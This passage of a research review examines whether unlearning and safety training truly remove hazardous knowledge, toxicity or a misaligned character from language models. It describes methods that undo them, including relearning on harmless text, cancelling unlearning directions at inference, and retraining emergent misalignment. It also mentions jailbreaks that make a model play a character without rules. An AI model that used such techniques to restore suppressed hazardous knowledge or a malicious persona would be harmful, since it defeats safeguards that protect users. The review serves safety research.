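*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, extended this to real benchmarks, using relearning texts with three degrees of relevance. For WMDP, these were background paragraphs on the tested subjects, general college biology text, and *lorem ipsum*, which is meaningless placeholder text. The researchers measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.12 after unlearning by gradient ascent. Relearning raised it to 0.31 with the background paragraphs, 0.17 with the college biology text, and 0.15 with *lorem ipsum*. They concluded that recovery depends on how relevant the text is, although even meaningless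 text has some effect.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two problems with this comparison. The three texts differed in length, and *BLUR* trained on each for the same number of passes, so longer texts gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gave every text the same number of updates and recorded the best score for each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter benchmark, the Latin did about as well as paragraphs about Harry.

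They proposed that what matters is syntactic similarity, by which they mean a shared sentence form. They measured it with

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other and |s| is a sentence's length. Identical sentences score 1.

One experiment used TOFU's fictitious authors to separate form from topic. A model that had learned about 200 authors was made to unlearn ten, then asked for the forgotten authors' full names, given details such as their date and place of birth. One relearning set was close to these test questions in topic. It asked other questions about the same people, often with the forgotten name in the text. The other set was close in form, asking for the full names of different authors. Its average similarity to the test questions was 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first set.

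In one set of runs, training on questions about other authors restored up to 80% of the forgotten names, while training on questions about the same authors restored none. Yoon, Hong and colleagues also gave both kinds of training to a model that had never learned about the ten authors, and it produced none of their names. The names must therefore have survived unlearning, rather than come from the new text.

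Their explanation is that gradient-based unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrases in an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", and has much less effect on the name that follows. When they tested this by supplying the opening of the answer, the unlearned model gave the correct name about 90% of the time without further training. Retraining on questions about other authors' names presumably recovers the forgotten names because it restores the same opening.

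#### How far the result extends

TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, and the model learned the facts through fine-tuning. The two relearning sets also differ in more than sentence form. Questions about other authors' full names cover the same kind of fact as the test, so the model may have recovered a general ability to name authors as well as a particular phrase.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues repeated the test on what Llama-2-7B had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining. Training on questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored the model's answers about Harry. Training on paragraphs about Harry had little effect, even though they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. But the paragraphs were continuous prose, while the other set consisted of questions and answers. Llama-2-7B was a base model, so training in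 question answering might have improved its score on any subject. Some scores ended above those of the original model, which also suggests this. Ruling it out would have required giving the original model the same training, as Deeb and Roger did for their recovery rate.

A test on WMDP answers part of this objection. Researchers took a passage from a biochemistry review that the model had been made to forget and replaced its important terms with words such as "caravans" and "stalactites". Training on this nonsense almost fully restored the model's answers about the passage. Training on questions and answers in the test's format was much less effective, so practice with that format cannot be the main cause of the recovery. But the rewritten passage still named the enzyme that the original was about and kept some technical vocabulary, so its topic was not entirely removed.

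The measure of similarity is also crude. On the Harry Potter benchmark, the Latin filler scored 0.182, compared with 0.189 for paragraphs about Harry and 0.177 for text about wizards. Yoon, Hong and colleagues use these close scores to explain why the three texts worked about equally well. But if English prose and meaningless Latin score about the same, scores in this range probably reveal little about grammar. The much larger difference in the TOFU experiment is more convincing, and two other measures of sentence structure confirmed it.

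The two explanations may be compatible. Xiao and colleagues found that relearning easily reverses the changes that unlearning makes to the dominant components of a model's representations. Perhaps these components reflect both topic and sentence structure, in which case training on new text that shares either could reverse some of the unlearning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more general condition: training on one text revives a forgotten text if the resulting weight changes also make the forgotten text more likely. According to the paper, text on a related topic should meet this condition, but the topic does not have to be related. However, the paper's mathematics covers only knowledge learned in fine-tuning, and models learn WMDP's hazardous knowledge in pretraining.

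#### Varying the forget set

If unlearning suppresses a repeated phrase instead of the fact, a forget set with more varied wording should work better. Yoon, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions about the forgotten authors in many forms, which they call syntactic diversification. This lowered the average similarity between the forget set and the relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. With enough unlearning, questions about other authors' names no longer brought the forgotten names back, and neither did supplying the opening of the answer.

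The model also reached this point sooner, so it lost less of its other knowledge. It averaged 0.31 on the authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions. A smaller open model, Llama-3-8B, wrote paraphrases that worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

The result is promising, but the relearning questions were still of the original, uniform type. A harder test would make them as varied as the new forget set. The remedy also requires a developer to know which facts to paraphrase. This is easy for ten invented authors but much harder for a whole field of hazardous knowledge.

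### Unlearning and ordinary safety training

Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous questions. Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge itself, so that an attacker who gets round the refusal gains nothing. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether it removes the knowledge.

Łucki and colleagues compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. One had undergone RMU, and another had undergone negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of gradient ascent that treats answers from the forget set as examples to avoid. The third had ordinary safety training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Here the preferred answer to a hazardous question was a refusal. To make the comparison fair, they applied DPO only to the subjects that the other methods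 targeted. They counted the option to which each model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have refused to reply.

The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4. The harmless text was ten examples from the retain set. The last column is the share of the lost accuracy that came back.

| Method | Before further training | After harmless text | Share recovered |
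|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% |
| DPO (safety training) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% |

With more harmless text, all three models recovered fully. Five examples from the forget set restored about as much as the ten harmless examples after RMU and DPO, and less after NPO. The numbers of examples differ, but this is further evidence that text does not have to be about the forgotten subject to restore knowledge of it.

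Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without changing any weights, so the model could not have learned the answers in the process. They identified the directions that unlearning had introduced in the model's internal activity and cancelled them while the model was running. Accuracy rose to 64.7% for the model unlearned with RMU, 50.7% with DPO and 45.1% with NPO. They concluded that unlearning, like safety training, mostly obscures knowledge, and questioned whether it offers any practical advantage.

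Their own results are less uniform. RMU was easier to reverse than safety training, while NPO was harder, and they describe NPO as showing signs of deeper unlearning. A badly damaged model can also seem to resist relearning, because it has trouble answering anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that several versions of Llama-3.1-8B that seemed resistant had in fact collapsed. But damage does not explain why NPO was harder to reverse than DPO. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the original Zephyr scored 58.1%, the NPO model 52.1% and the DPO model 49.7%.

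In an appendix, Yoon, Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison using the TOFU authors. They tested gradient ascent and NPO against two forms of safety training, DPO and training the model to say "I don't know", which other papers count as unlearning. The safety-trained models stopped giving the forgotten names sooner, but they recovered almost completely within a few updates when trained on questions about other authors' names. The models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered less. Both studies found NPO more durable than DPO, the first using knowledge from pretraining and the second using invented facts from fine-tuning. The second comparison did not include RMU, so it is not evidence that unlearning methods as a group are more durable than safety training.

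DPO is the most relevant method in these experiments to the argument about characters, because developers use this kind of preference training to shape how an assistant behaves. If a few harmless examples can undo most of its effect on hazardous knowledge, its effect on an undesired character might be as easy to undo. But in both studies, DPO only had to make a model withhold particular facts, which it could do without changing what the model knew. Training against a malicious character targets the behaviour directly, and it usually covers many more situations than questions about one subject. Toxicity is a closer test because it is a way of behaving rather than a set of answers.

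## Toxic language tested with the same attacks

Toxicity is the tendency to produce abusive or hateful text, which can be about almost any subject. Models learn it from web text in pretraining, and developers try to suppress it in post-training. Researchers usually measure it by giving a model the opening of a sentence and having a classifier score the continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

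### How preference training routes around toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changes inside GPT-2 Medium, a small model with no safety training. They concentrated on its MLP layers, which repeatedly add information to the model's representation of the text. The output of one such layer is

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ·vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x·kᵢ)

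Here x is the current representation. Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The better x matches kᵢ, the higher the activation mᵢ and the more of vᵢ the neuron adds.

Lee and colleagues looked for neurons that promote toxicity by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using 561,808 labelled online comments. The classifier was right 94% of the time and gave them a direction that represents toxicity. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. The top ones made swear words and insults more likely, and subtracting just one while the model was writing lowered its average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305.

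Next they applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same sentence. Toxicity fell to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Yet the model's weights, including the toxic value vectors, hardly changed. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the model.

Before DPO, a provocative prompt produces a representation that matches the keys of the toxic neurons, which activate and push the model towards an insult. DPO slightly changes the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons are inactive on such prompts, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero, so it subtracts a little of whatever DPO added to its value vector. Together, these small contributions shift the representation away from the toxic neurons' keys, so the toxic neurons activate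 less.

Lee and colleagues then enlarged the keys of seven toxic neurons, so that more representations would activate them. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model's fluency did not decline. New learning cannot explain the increase, because the model was not trained further. But the comparison does not include the original GPT-2 with the same keys enlarged. If that model had become even more toxic, part of DPO's effect would have survived the change.

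*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Lee co-authored, makes this more likely. It copied the post-DPO activations of the 256 most toxic neurons into the original model. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Only slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity, while the others moved towards it. Enlarging seven keys can't have reversed all these shifts, so it probably added enough toxicity to outweigh them.

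Both papers conclude that the machinery from pretraining survives. Yang and colleagues describe it as "thinly masked" and suggest that a small disruption anywhere in the model could bring the harm back. They infer this from the mechanism and did not test it with further training.

### Harmless data and chat models

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, ran a more direct test. They fine-tuned six chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content, and gave each model 2,400 prompts before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies for the four models with a public base version.

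| Model | Base version | Chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Of the other two, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini rose from 3.5% to 6.6% and its Phi-3.5-mini from 3.9% to 6.4%. Only Llama-2 showed no credible change, and its developers had reduced its toxicity by the smallest proportion.

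Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B ended slightly less toxic than their base versions, as they would if fine-tuning on Dolly had undone most of their post-training. But Gemma-2B ended much more toxic than its base version, so something else must have contributed. Hawkins and colleagues did not fine-tune the base versions on Dolly, so their results don't show whether the data makes any model more toxic. The increase in toxicity could reflect the return of a suppressed tendency or general damage to the safeguards.

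### Erasing the representations of toxic text

Since DPO leaves in place the parts of the model that produce toxic text, some researchers have tried to make them unusable. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat so that its internal activity on harmful text was close to random noise. They then fine-tuned it on 351 toxic examples. In their strongest attack, toxicity rose from 0.24 to 0.71 in the ordinary chat model and from 0.05 to 0.76 in a version treated with gradient ascent, but fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in the version trained with noise. Training on toxic text would not normally make a model less toxic, so the model may have been writing broken text on these prompts.

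Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, developed a more selective method, REPO. It uses the same pairs of toxic and harmless continuations as Lee and colleagues. A small auxiliary network, the discriminator, looks at the model's representation of each token (a word or part of a word) and guesses which kind of continuation the token came from. The discriminator learns to guess better while the language model learns to make the guess harder. The language model's objective is to minimise

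α·L_retain − (1 − α)·L_dom

where L_dom is the discriminator's error and α sets the balance between the two terms. L_retain measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original model's, which keeps it from fooling the discriminator by scrambling everything.

The discriminator reads the last layer before the model predicts the next token. If toxic and harmless continuations of a sentence have the same representation there, the model has to make the same predictions for both, so it can't continue with toxic text. Classifying tokens one at a time also matters, because when Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues averaged the representations over short segments instead, the changes spread to harmless words and the results got worse.

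They compared REPO with NPO, DPO, RMU and Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful text. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned each detoxified model on ten toxic examples from the forget set or on harmless continuations from the retain set, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows toxicity scores on the same 1,199 provocative prompts. The original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and the original Gemma-2B, a base model, scored 0.486.

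| Model and method | After detoxification | After ten toxic examples | After harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| GPT-2, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| GPT-2, RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 |
| GPT-2, Circuit Breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 |
| Gemma, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| Gemma, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
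| Gemma, RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 |
| Gemma, Circuit Breakers | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 |

On GPT-2, ten toxic examples brought back 46% of the toxicity that DPO had removed and 29% of what REPO had removed. On Gemma, the figures were 25% and 15%. REPO was more durable on both models, but even DPO held up better than in Łucki and colleagues' test on hazardous knowledge, where a handful of examples undid most of its effect. The models and measures differ too much for a close comparison.

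Harmless text had almost no effect in most cases, which seems to contradict the results from Dolly. The choice of text may explain the difference. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used harmless continuations from the dataset they had used for detoxification. DPO had trained the model to prefer this kind of text and REPO had used it as an anchor, so more of it would tend to reinforce the detoxification. Dolly was new material in a different format. The paper gives the number of harmless examples as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another.

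DPO on Gemma is the exception, with the same score after training on harmless text as after training on toxic examples. The two scores also match on the paper's other test set, at 0.169, so this may be a copying error. If the figures are right, training on harmless text restored a quarter of the lost toxicity.

#### What survives erasure

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also repeated an attack from Łucki and colleagues that requires no training and cancels the directions introduced by unlearning. On GPT-2, the attack raised toxicity to 0.308 after REPO and 0.315 after DPO, so the model erased with REPO had kept about as much toxic behavior as the one given ordinary preference training with DPO. On Gemma, the attack barely changed toxicity after either method (0.217 for REPO and 0.248 for DPO).

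REPO changes the weights more than DPO does, especially in the later layers, which fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that distance from the original weights makes relearning harder. But the key and value vectors most aligned with toxicity still have a cosine similarity close to one with their original versions. REPO mainly changes how strongly the corresponding neurons activate. "Erasure" therefore fairly describes what REPO aims to do to the representations, but much of the mechanism for toxicity that Lee and colleagues identified is still in the weights.

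### When the relearning examples teach the behaviour

Two models were more toxic after the relearning test than before unlearning. GPT-2 treated with Circuit Breakers had a toxicity score of 0.678, against 0.513 for the original model, and Gemma treated with RMU scored 0.579, against 0.486. The return of an old tendency can't by itself explain scores above the original, so the ten examples must have taught these models something or changed them in some other way.

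Deeb and Roger could avoid this problem by relearning some facts and testing unrelated ones. It is much harder to separate relearning from testing with toxicity, because every toxic example demonstrates the behaviour under test. *RepSelect* (2026) divided examples of animal abuse into 371 for unlearning, 371 for relearning and 128 for testing. It used this subject because the harmful replies need no special knowledge, so the test isolates the tendency to produce them. It also paired each harmful example with a harmless one that differs only in the harmful concept, such as "nurture" in place of "torture", and used the harmless examples as the retain set. The division prevents a model from passing the test by memorising replies, but the 371 relearning examples could still teach cruelty to a model that had none.

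Rosati and colleagues' experiments on harmful questions show how much such training can teach a model. They trained a network with random weights, which had never learned anything, on 10,000 harmful answers. In the mildest of their three attacks, its harmfulness score reached 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the chat model after the same training. With 1,000 answers in the two stronger attacks, the chat model scored higher, at about 0.74 against 0.48. But the chat model also began with a command of English, so its lead is weak evidence about harmful tendencies in particular.

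A more useful control is the original model after the same relearning, which Deeb and Roger use in their recovery rate. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues do not report this control, so the percentages above mix recovery with new learning. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) includes it in an experiment on cruelty. A technique called disruption masking kept some advantage over the control after relearning, but another, meta-learning, did not help at all, which the researchers found puzzling. They suggest that cruel tendencies may be more "shallow" than the skills and knowledge they studied elsewhere, and conclude that unlearning such tendencies seems possible but needs better methods.

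### Knowledge and toxicity side by side

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, applied unlearning to dangerous knowledge and toxicity in the same four models. They argue that the two need different methods because models represent them differently. According to earlier research they cite, a model recalls a fact in a fairly orderly way, drawing on the subject of a sentence mainly in early layers, the object in early to middle layers, and the last token in middle to late layers. Post-training leaves these locations largely unchanged.

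Toxicity seems to be more spread out within the model. Atil and colleagues trained separate toxicity classifiers on many layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, although directions from late layers were more similar. Within a single layer, many dimensions contributed to the direction. A method that acts on one layer or a few neurons would therefore miss much of what makes the model toxic.

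For knowledge, they modified RMU so that it controls only the direction of a representation and not its length, and so that it adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining during training. This objective lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. Their objective for toxicity instead minimises

L_forget = Σ (hᵢ · dᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the representation of a toxic text's last token at layer i and dᵢ is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss is zero when the representation has no component along the toxicity direction in any of the chosen layers. They applied it to nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, and toxicity fell by 6–24%.

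The table combines forgetting and retained general knowledge in one score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The new methods are the modified RMU for knowledge and the nine-layer objective for toxicity.

| Model | Knowledge: original | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new method | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
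| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The clearest evidence that toxicity and knowledge differ comes from Mistral, where RMU worked well on knowledge but slightly worsened the toxicity score. On Llama and Qwen, RMU failed on knowledge too, so its failure on toxicity there is only weak evidence of a difference. The new knowledge method scored zero on Llama, probably because the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. Atil and colleagues do not report the reverse experiment, in which the toxicity objective would target knowledge.

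RMU lowered toxicity in Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' experiments, but largely by breaking the model. The model's output on toxic prompts was mostly unintelligible. Its perplexity (which measures how badly a model predicts text) on toxic continuations was about 2,080, compared with 18 for the original model.

Atil and colleagues did not test relearning, so their results do not show whether toxicity returns more or less easily than knowledge. The results do make it risky to assume that a method that resists relearning of facts will also resist relearning of dispositions. CIR, the filter behind the best results on hazardous facts, relies on the assumption that patterns shared by many texts have little to do with any particular fact. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) warns that this assumption may fail for tendencies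 such as deceptiveness and power-seeking, because the harmful patterns are common across texts.

If toxicity depends on these common patterns, a method that suppresses it has to change the components that recovered fastest in Xiao and colleagues' tests, and toxicity should return more easily than a well-hidden fact. The partial recovery after REPO and DPO does not obviously fit that prediction. However, the relearning used only ten examples, and changes spread over many layers may be harder to reverse than concentrated ones.

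## A misaligned character trained in, trained out and trained in again

Emergent misalignment is closer to a whole character than toxicity is, and it allows a cleaner test of whether a suppressed character can return. Researchers can train a malicious character into a model that did not show it, train it out with good data, and then train it in again, so they know what the model learned in fine-tuning and when.

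### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the first two of these steps in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. They tested the model with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

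They also used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Damage to safeguards cannot explain this, since the helpful-only model had none. In another experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller model, o3-mini, for bad answers. Safety training did make a difference there, and the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the ordinary one.

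Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then turned up these features one at a time in the original GPT-4o to see which caused misalignment.

The team called the most powerful feature the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When the team turned the feature up, GPT-4o answered like a comical villain. Turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

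The team had trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, so the feature must have existed before post-training. This supports the idea that fine-tuning selects a character the model has already learned. Turning up the feature in the original model, without fine-tuning, made it better at predicting the wrong answers in every advice dataset and worse at predicting nearly every set of correct answers. This suggests that fine-tuning selects a toxic character because enacting one is a quick way to fit bad data. But the misaligned models differed from one another. For example, those trained on insecure code more often expressed a wish for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of behavior.

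### Training the character out

Wang and colleagues next took the GPT-4o model that they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 training steps, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5%. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place, 200 in another and a few hundred in its abstract. By any of these counts, training the character out took far less data than the team had used to train it in.

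Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that good answers on almost any topic can train misalignment out. They made several misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each with bad answers from one combination of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). They then trained each version on good answers from every combination. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of 240 questions, whichever task had caused it. Misalignment spread less evenly and was usually strongest on the task that the bad answers came from. If good summaries can remove misalignment learned from bad advice, the training probably restores the usual assistant character rather than undoing a particular lesson.

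Some of OpenAI's results suggest that the realignment was incomplete. On a wider set of 179 questions, every kind of misbehaviour declined during training on secure code, but some kinds had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model realigned with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data on the original subject reverses the bad fine-tuning more fully, while good data on another subject mainly suppresses its broader effects.

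The toxic persona feature is consistent with this. In the model realigned with health advice, the feature's activity fell but stayed above the baseline, although the model had almost stopped giving misaligned answers. Similarly, when the team varied the proportion of bad data, the feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, but misaligned answers did not appear until the proportion was somewhere between 25% and 75%. Raised activity may therefore mean that a model is partway to enacting the character and would need less bad data to start doing so. The activity could also come from the habit of writing insecure code, which the health advice had not fully removed. Retraining the model on bad data might have settled the question, but the team did not try it.

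### Training it in again

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong trained a behaviour into a model, reversed it with opposite data and then exposed the model to the original kind of data again.

| Behaviour | First and second exposure | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Wrong or harmful advice | Correct advice |
| Safety | Safe answers to dangerous questions | Unsafe answers |
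| Positive sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews |
| Negative sentiment | Negative film reviews | Positive film reviews |

Huang and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. They first gave the models some general training in following instructions. They left Qwen out of the safety test because its base version had already had some safety training. The bad advice and the 44 questions that measured misalignment came from OpenAI's study.

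The main variable was the length of the first exposure. Huang and colleagues scored the model repeatedly during the reversal and started the second exposure from the point where its score matched the one it had before the first. Without this matching, a model that had learned the behaviour thoroughly might still show more of it after the reversal, and would then reach a high score sooner just because it started closer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match had to be within 0.005 for safety and sentiment. For misalignment they allowed 0.03, because a test with only 44 questions gives a noisier score.

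In all the tests, a longer first exposure made the behaviour return faster, which Huang and colleagues call the rehearsal priming effect. They warn that a few steps of training on bad advice can fully restore emergent misalignment in a model that training on correct advice had seemed to cure. The reversal was quick however long the first exposure had been, but the extra training left something behind that helped the behaviour to return.

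A residue in the weights should produce this kind of head start, which is hard to dismiss as an incomplete reversal because the scores were matched. The 44 questions cover much more than the advice in the training data, so broad misbehaviour returned, not just the habit of giving bad advice. But the second exposure used the same kind of data as the first, so some of the head start may come from familiarity with that dataset rather than from the character. A test closer to Deeb and Roger's would misalign a model with bad medical advice, realign it and then check whether it had a head start in learning from insecure code.

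### The rebound and driving forces

Huang and colleagues derived the effect from a theory of how fine-tuning changes a behaviour. They define an alignment score

S(θ) = E_x [ Σ π_θ(y | x) ], summed over the answers y that show the behaviour

Here x is a prompt, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y, and E_x is the average over prompts. S is the expected share of answers that show the behaviour. Despite its name, the score can measure any behaviour that a judge can recognise, including misalignment.

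The full theory tracks every token of an answer and uses a "kernel" to describe how training on one piece of text affects the model's predictions for another. In the simplest version, an answer is a single token and the kernel is the identity matrix, so the data for one answer has no direct effect on the scores that the model computes for others. One training step then changes S by approximately

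ΔS ≈ η·S(1 − S)·[ (a·p − b·p) + ((1 − S)·Σbᵢ² − S·Σaᵢ²) ]

where η sets the size of the step and p is the distribution of answers in the training data. The distribution a describes how the model divides its probability among answers that show the behaviour, and b does the same for all other answers. Each adds up to 1.

The driving force is a·p − b·p. It is positive if the training data resembles the model's own answers that show the behaviour more than it resembles the model's other answers. The rest of the expression in square brackets is the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state. It generally pushes a high score down and a low one up, so it works against both safety training and misalignment in the same way.

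The sum Σaᵢ² measures how narrow the behaviour is. It equals 1 for a model that always refuses in the same words and 0.1 for a model that uses ten refusals equally often. If S is 0.9 and the unsafe answers are varied enough that their contribution can be ignored, the rebound force is about −0.9 in the first model and −0.09 in the second. The theory therefore predicts that a narrow behaviour is easier to reverse.

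Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers to the same dangerous questions. One set repeated a single refusal, another used ten refusals, and a third contained ordinary safe answers written by another model. The fourth rewrote those answers in ten styles, such as poetic or technical. Models trained on more varied answers became safer. They also lost their safety more slowly than equally safe models trained on less varied answers, whether the reversal used unsafe answers or general instruction data unrelated to safety. Yoon, Hong and colleagues also found that unlearning worked better when they varied the wording of the forget set.

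#### How a matched score can hide a residue

The model's overall distribution of answers is S·a + (1 − S)·b. Reversal can return S to its starting value without restoring a or b, and a test that measures only S will not detect the difference. Suppose that two models each give malicious answers 2% of the time. The first model's malicious answers are spread evenly over a hundred kinds. The second was previously trained on one of these kinds, which still makes up half of its malicious answers. If new training data consists entirely of that kind, a·p is 0.01 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, so the driving force is fifty times as strong in the second even though both have the same score.

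The score matching is also weak when S is close to zero, because a small difference in S then changes the factor S(1 − S) by a large proportion. If a model's original misalignment score were 1%, the tolerance of 0.03 would let the second exposure start from almost 4%. The factor would then be nearly four times as large, and the behaviour would return faster even without any residue. This would account for the trend only if the models with longer first exposures also tended to start the second from higher scores. It is an unlikely explanation for the results on safety and sentiment, where the matching was much stricter, but those results are less closely related to a malicious character.

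No one can measure a and b fully in a large model, because they cover every possible answer, so Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as consistent with the theory rather than as a direct measurement of the forces. The theory also assumes the kernel stays roughly stable, which is plausible for fine-tuning on limited data but uncertain at industrial scale. It does not yet cover DPO or other training on human preferences.

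#### Relearning in unlearned models

Huang and colleagues suggest that the same theory could explain benign relearning. Here, S is the share of answers that do not reveal the unlearned knowledge, and b is the distribution of answers that do. Unlearning raises S but may leave b largely intact. Harmless text could then strengthen the revealing answers and lower S again.

They call this only a candidate explanation. It leaves out knowledge from pretraining and covers only methods that act on token probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO. That excludes RMU, the easiest method to reverse in Łucki and colleagues' test. The theory may therefore link characters to some unlearned facts, but it doesn't explain the main results on hazardous knowledge.

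### The response-length objection

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran similar cycles and at first found nearly the opposite. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the reverse cycle, starting and ending with safe advice. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

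The risky advice quickly misaligned the model, and about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign it. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. If that result had held up, it would have meant that training a character out makes it harder to bring back.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. They conclude that misalignment and realignment both depend heavily on superficial properties of the data.

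The speed of realignment is less clear. According to the abstract, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared once response length was controlled for. But the caption to the graph of the length-matched run describes realignment soon after the change, and the discussion gives no rates for that run. The paper also does not explain why length mattered so much. The difference in length may have given the model an easy way to tell the two kinds of data apart, so that it learned to associate bad advice with short answers instead of changing its character in general.

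The objection applies most directly to claims about how quickly good data realigns a model, but length does not obviously explain OpenAI's results. Health advice must differ from insecure code in length and form far more than secure code does, yet it was slightly less effective at realigning the model. Askin and colleagues' results also make it less likely that quick realignment depends on one peculiar dataset, although good and bad answers could differ in length in many datasets.

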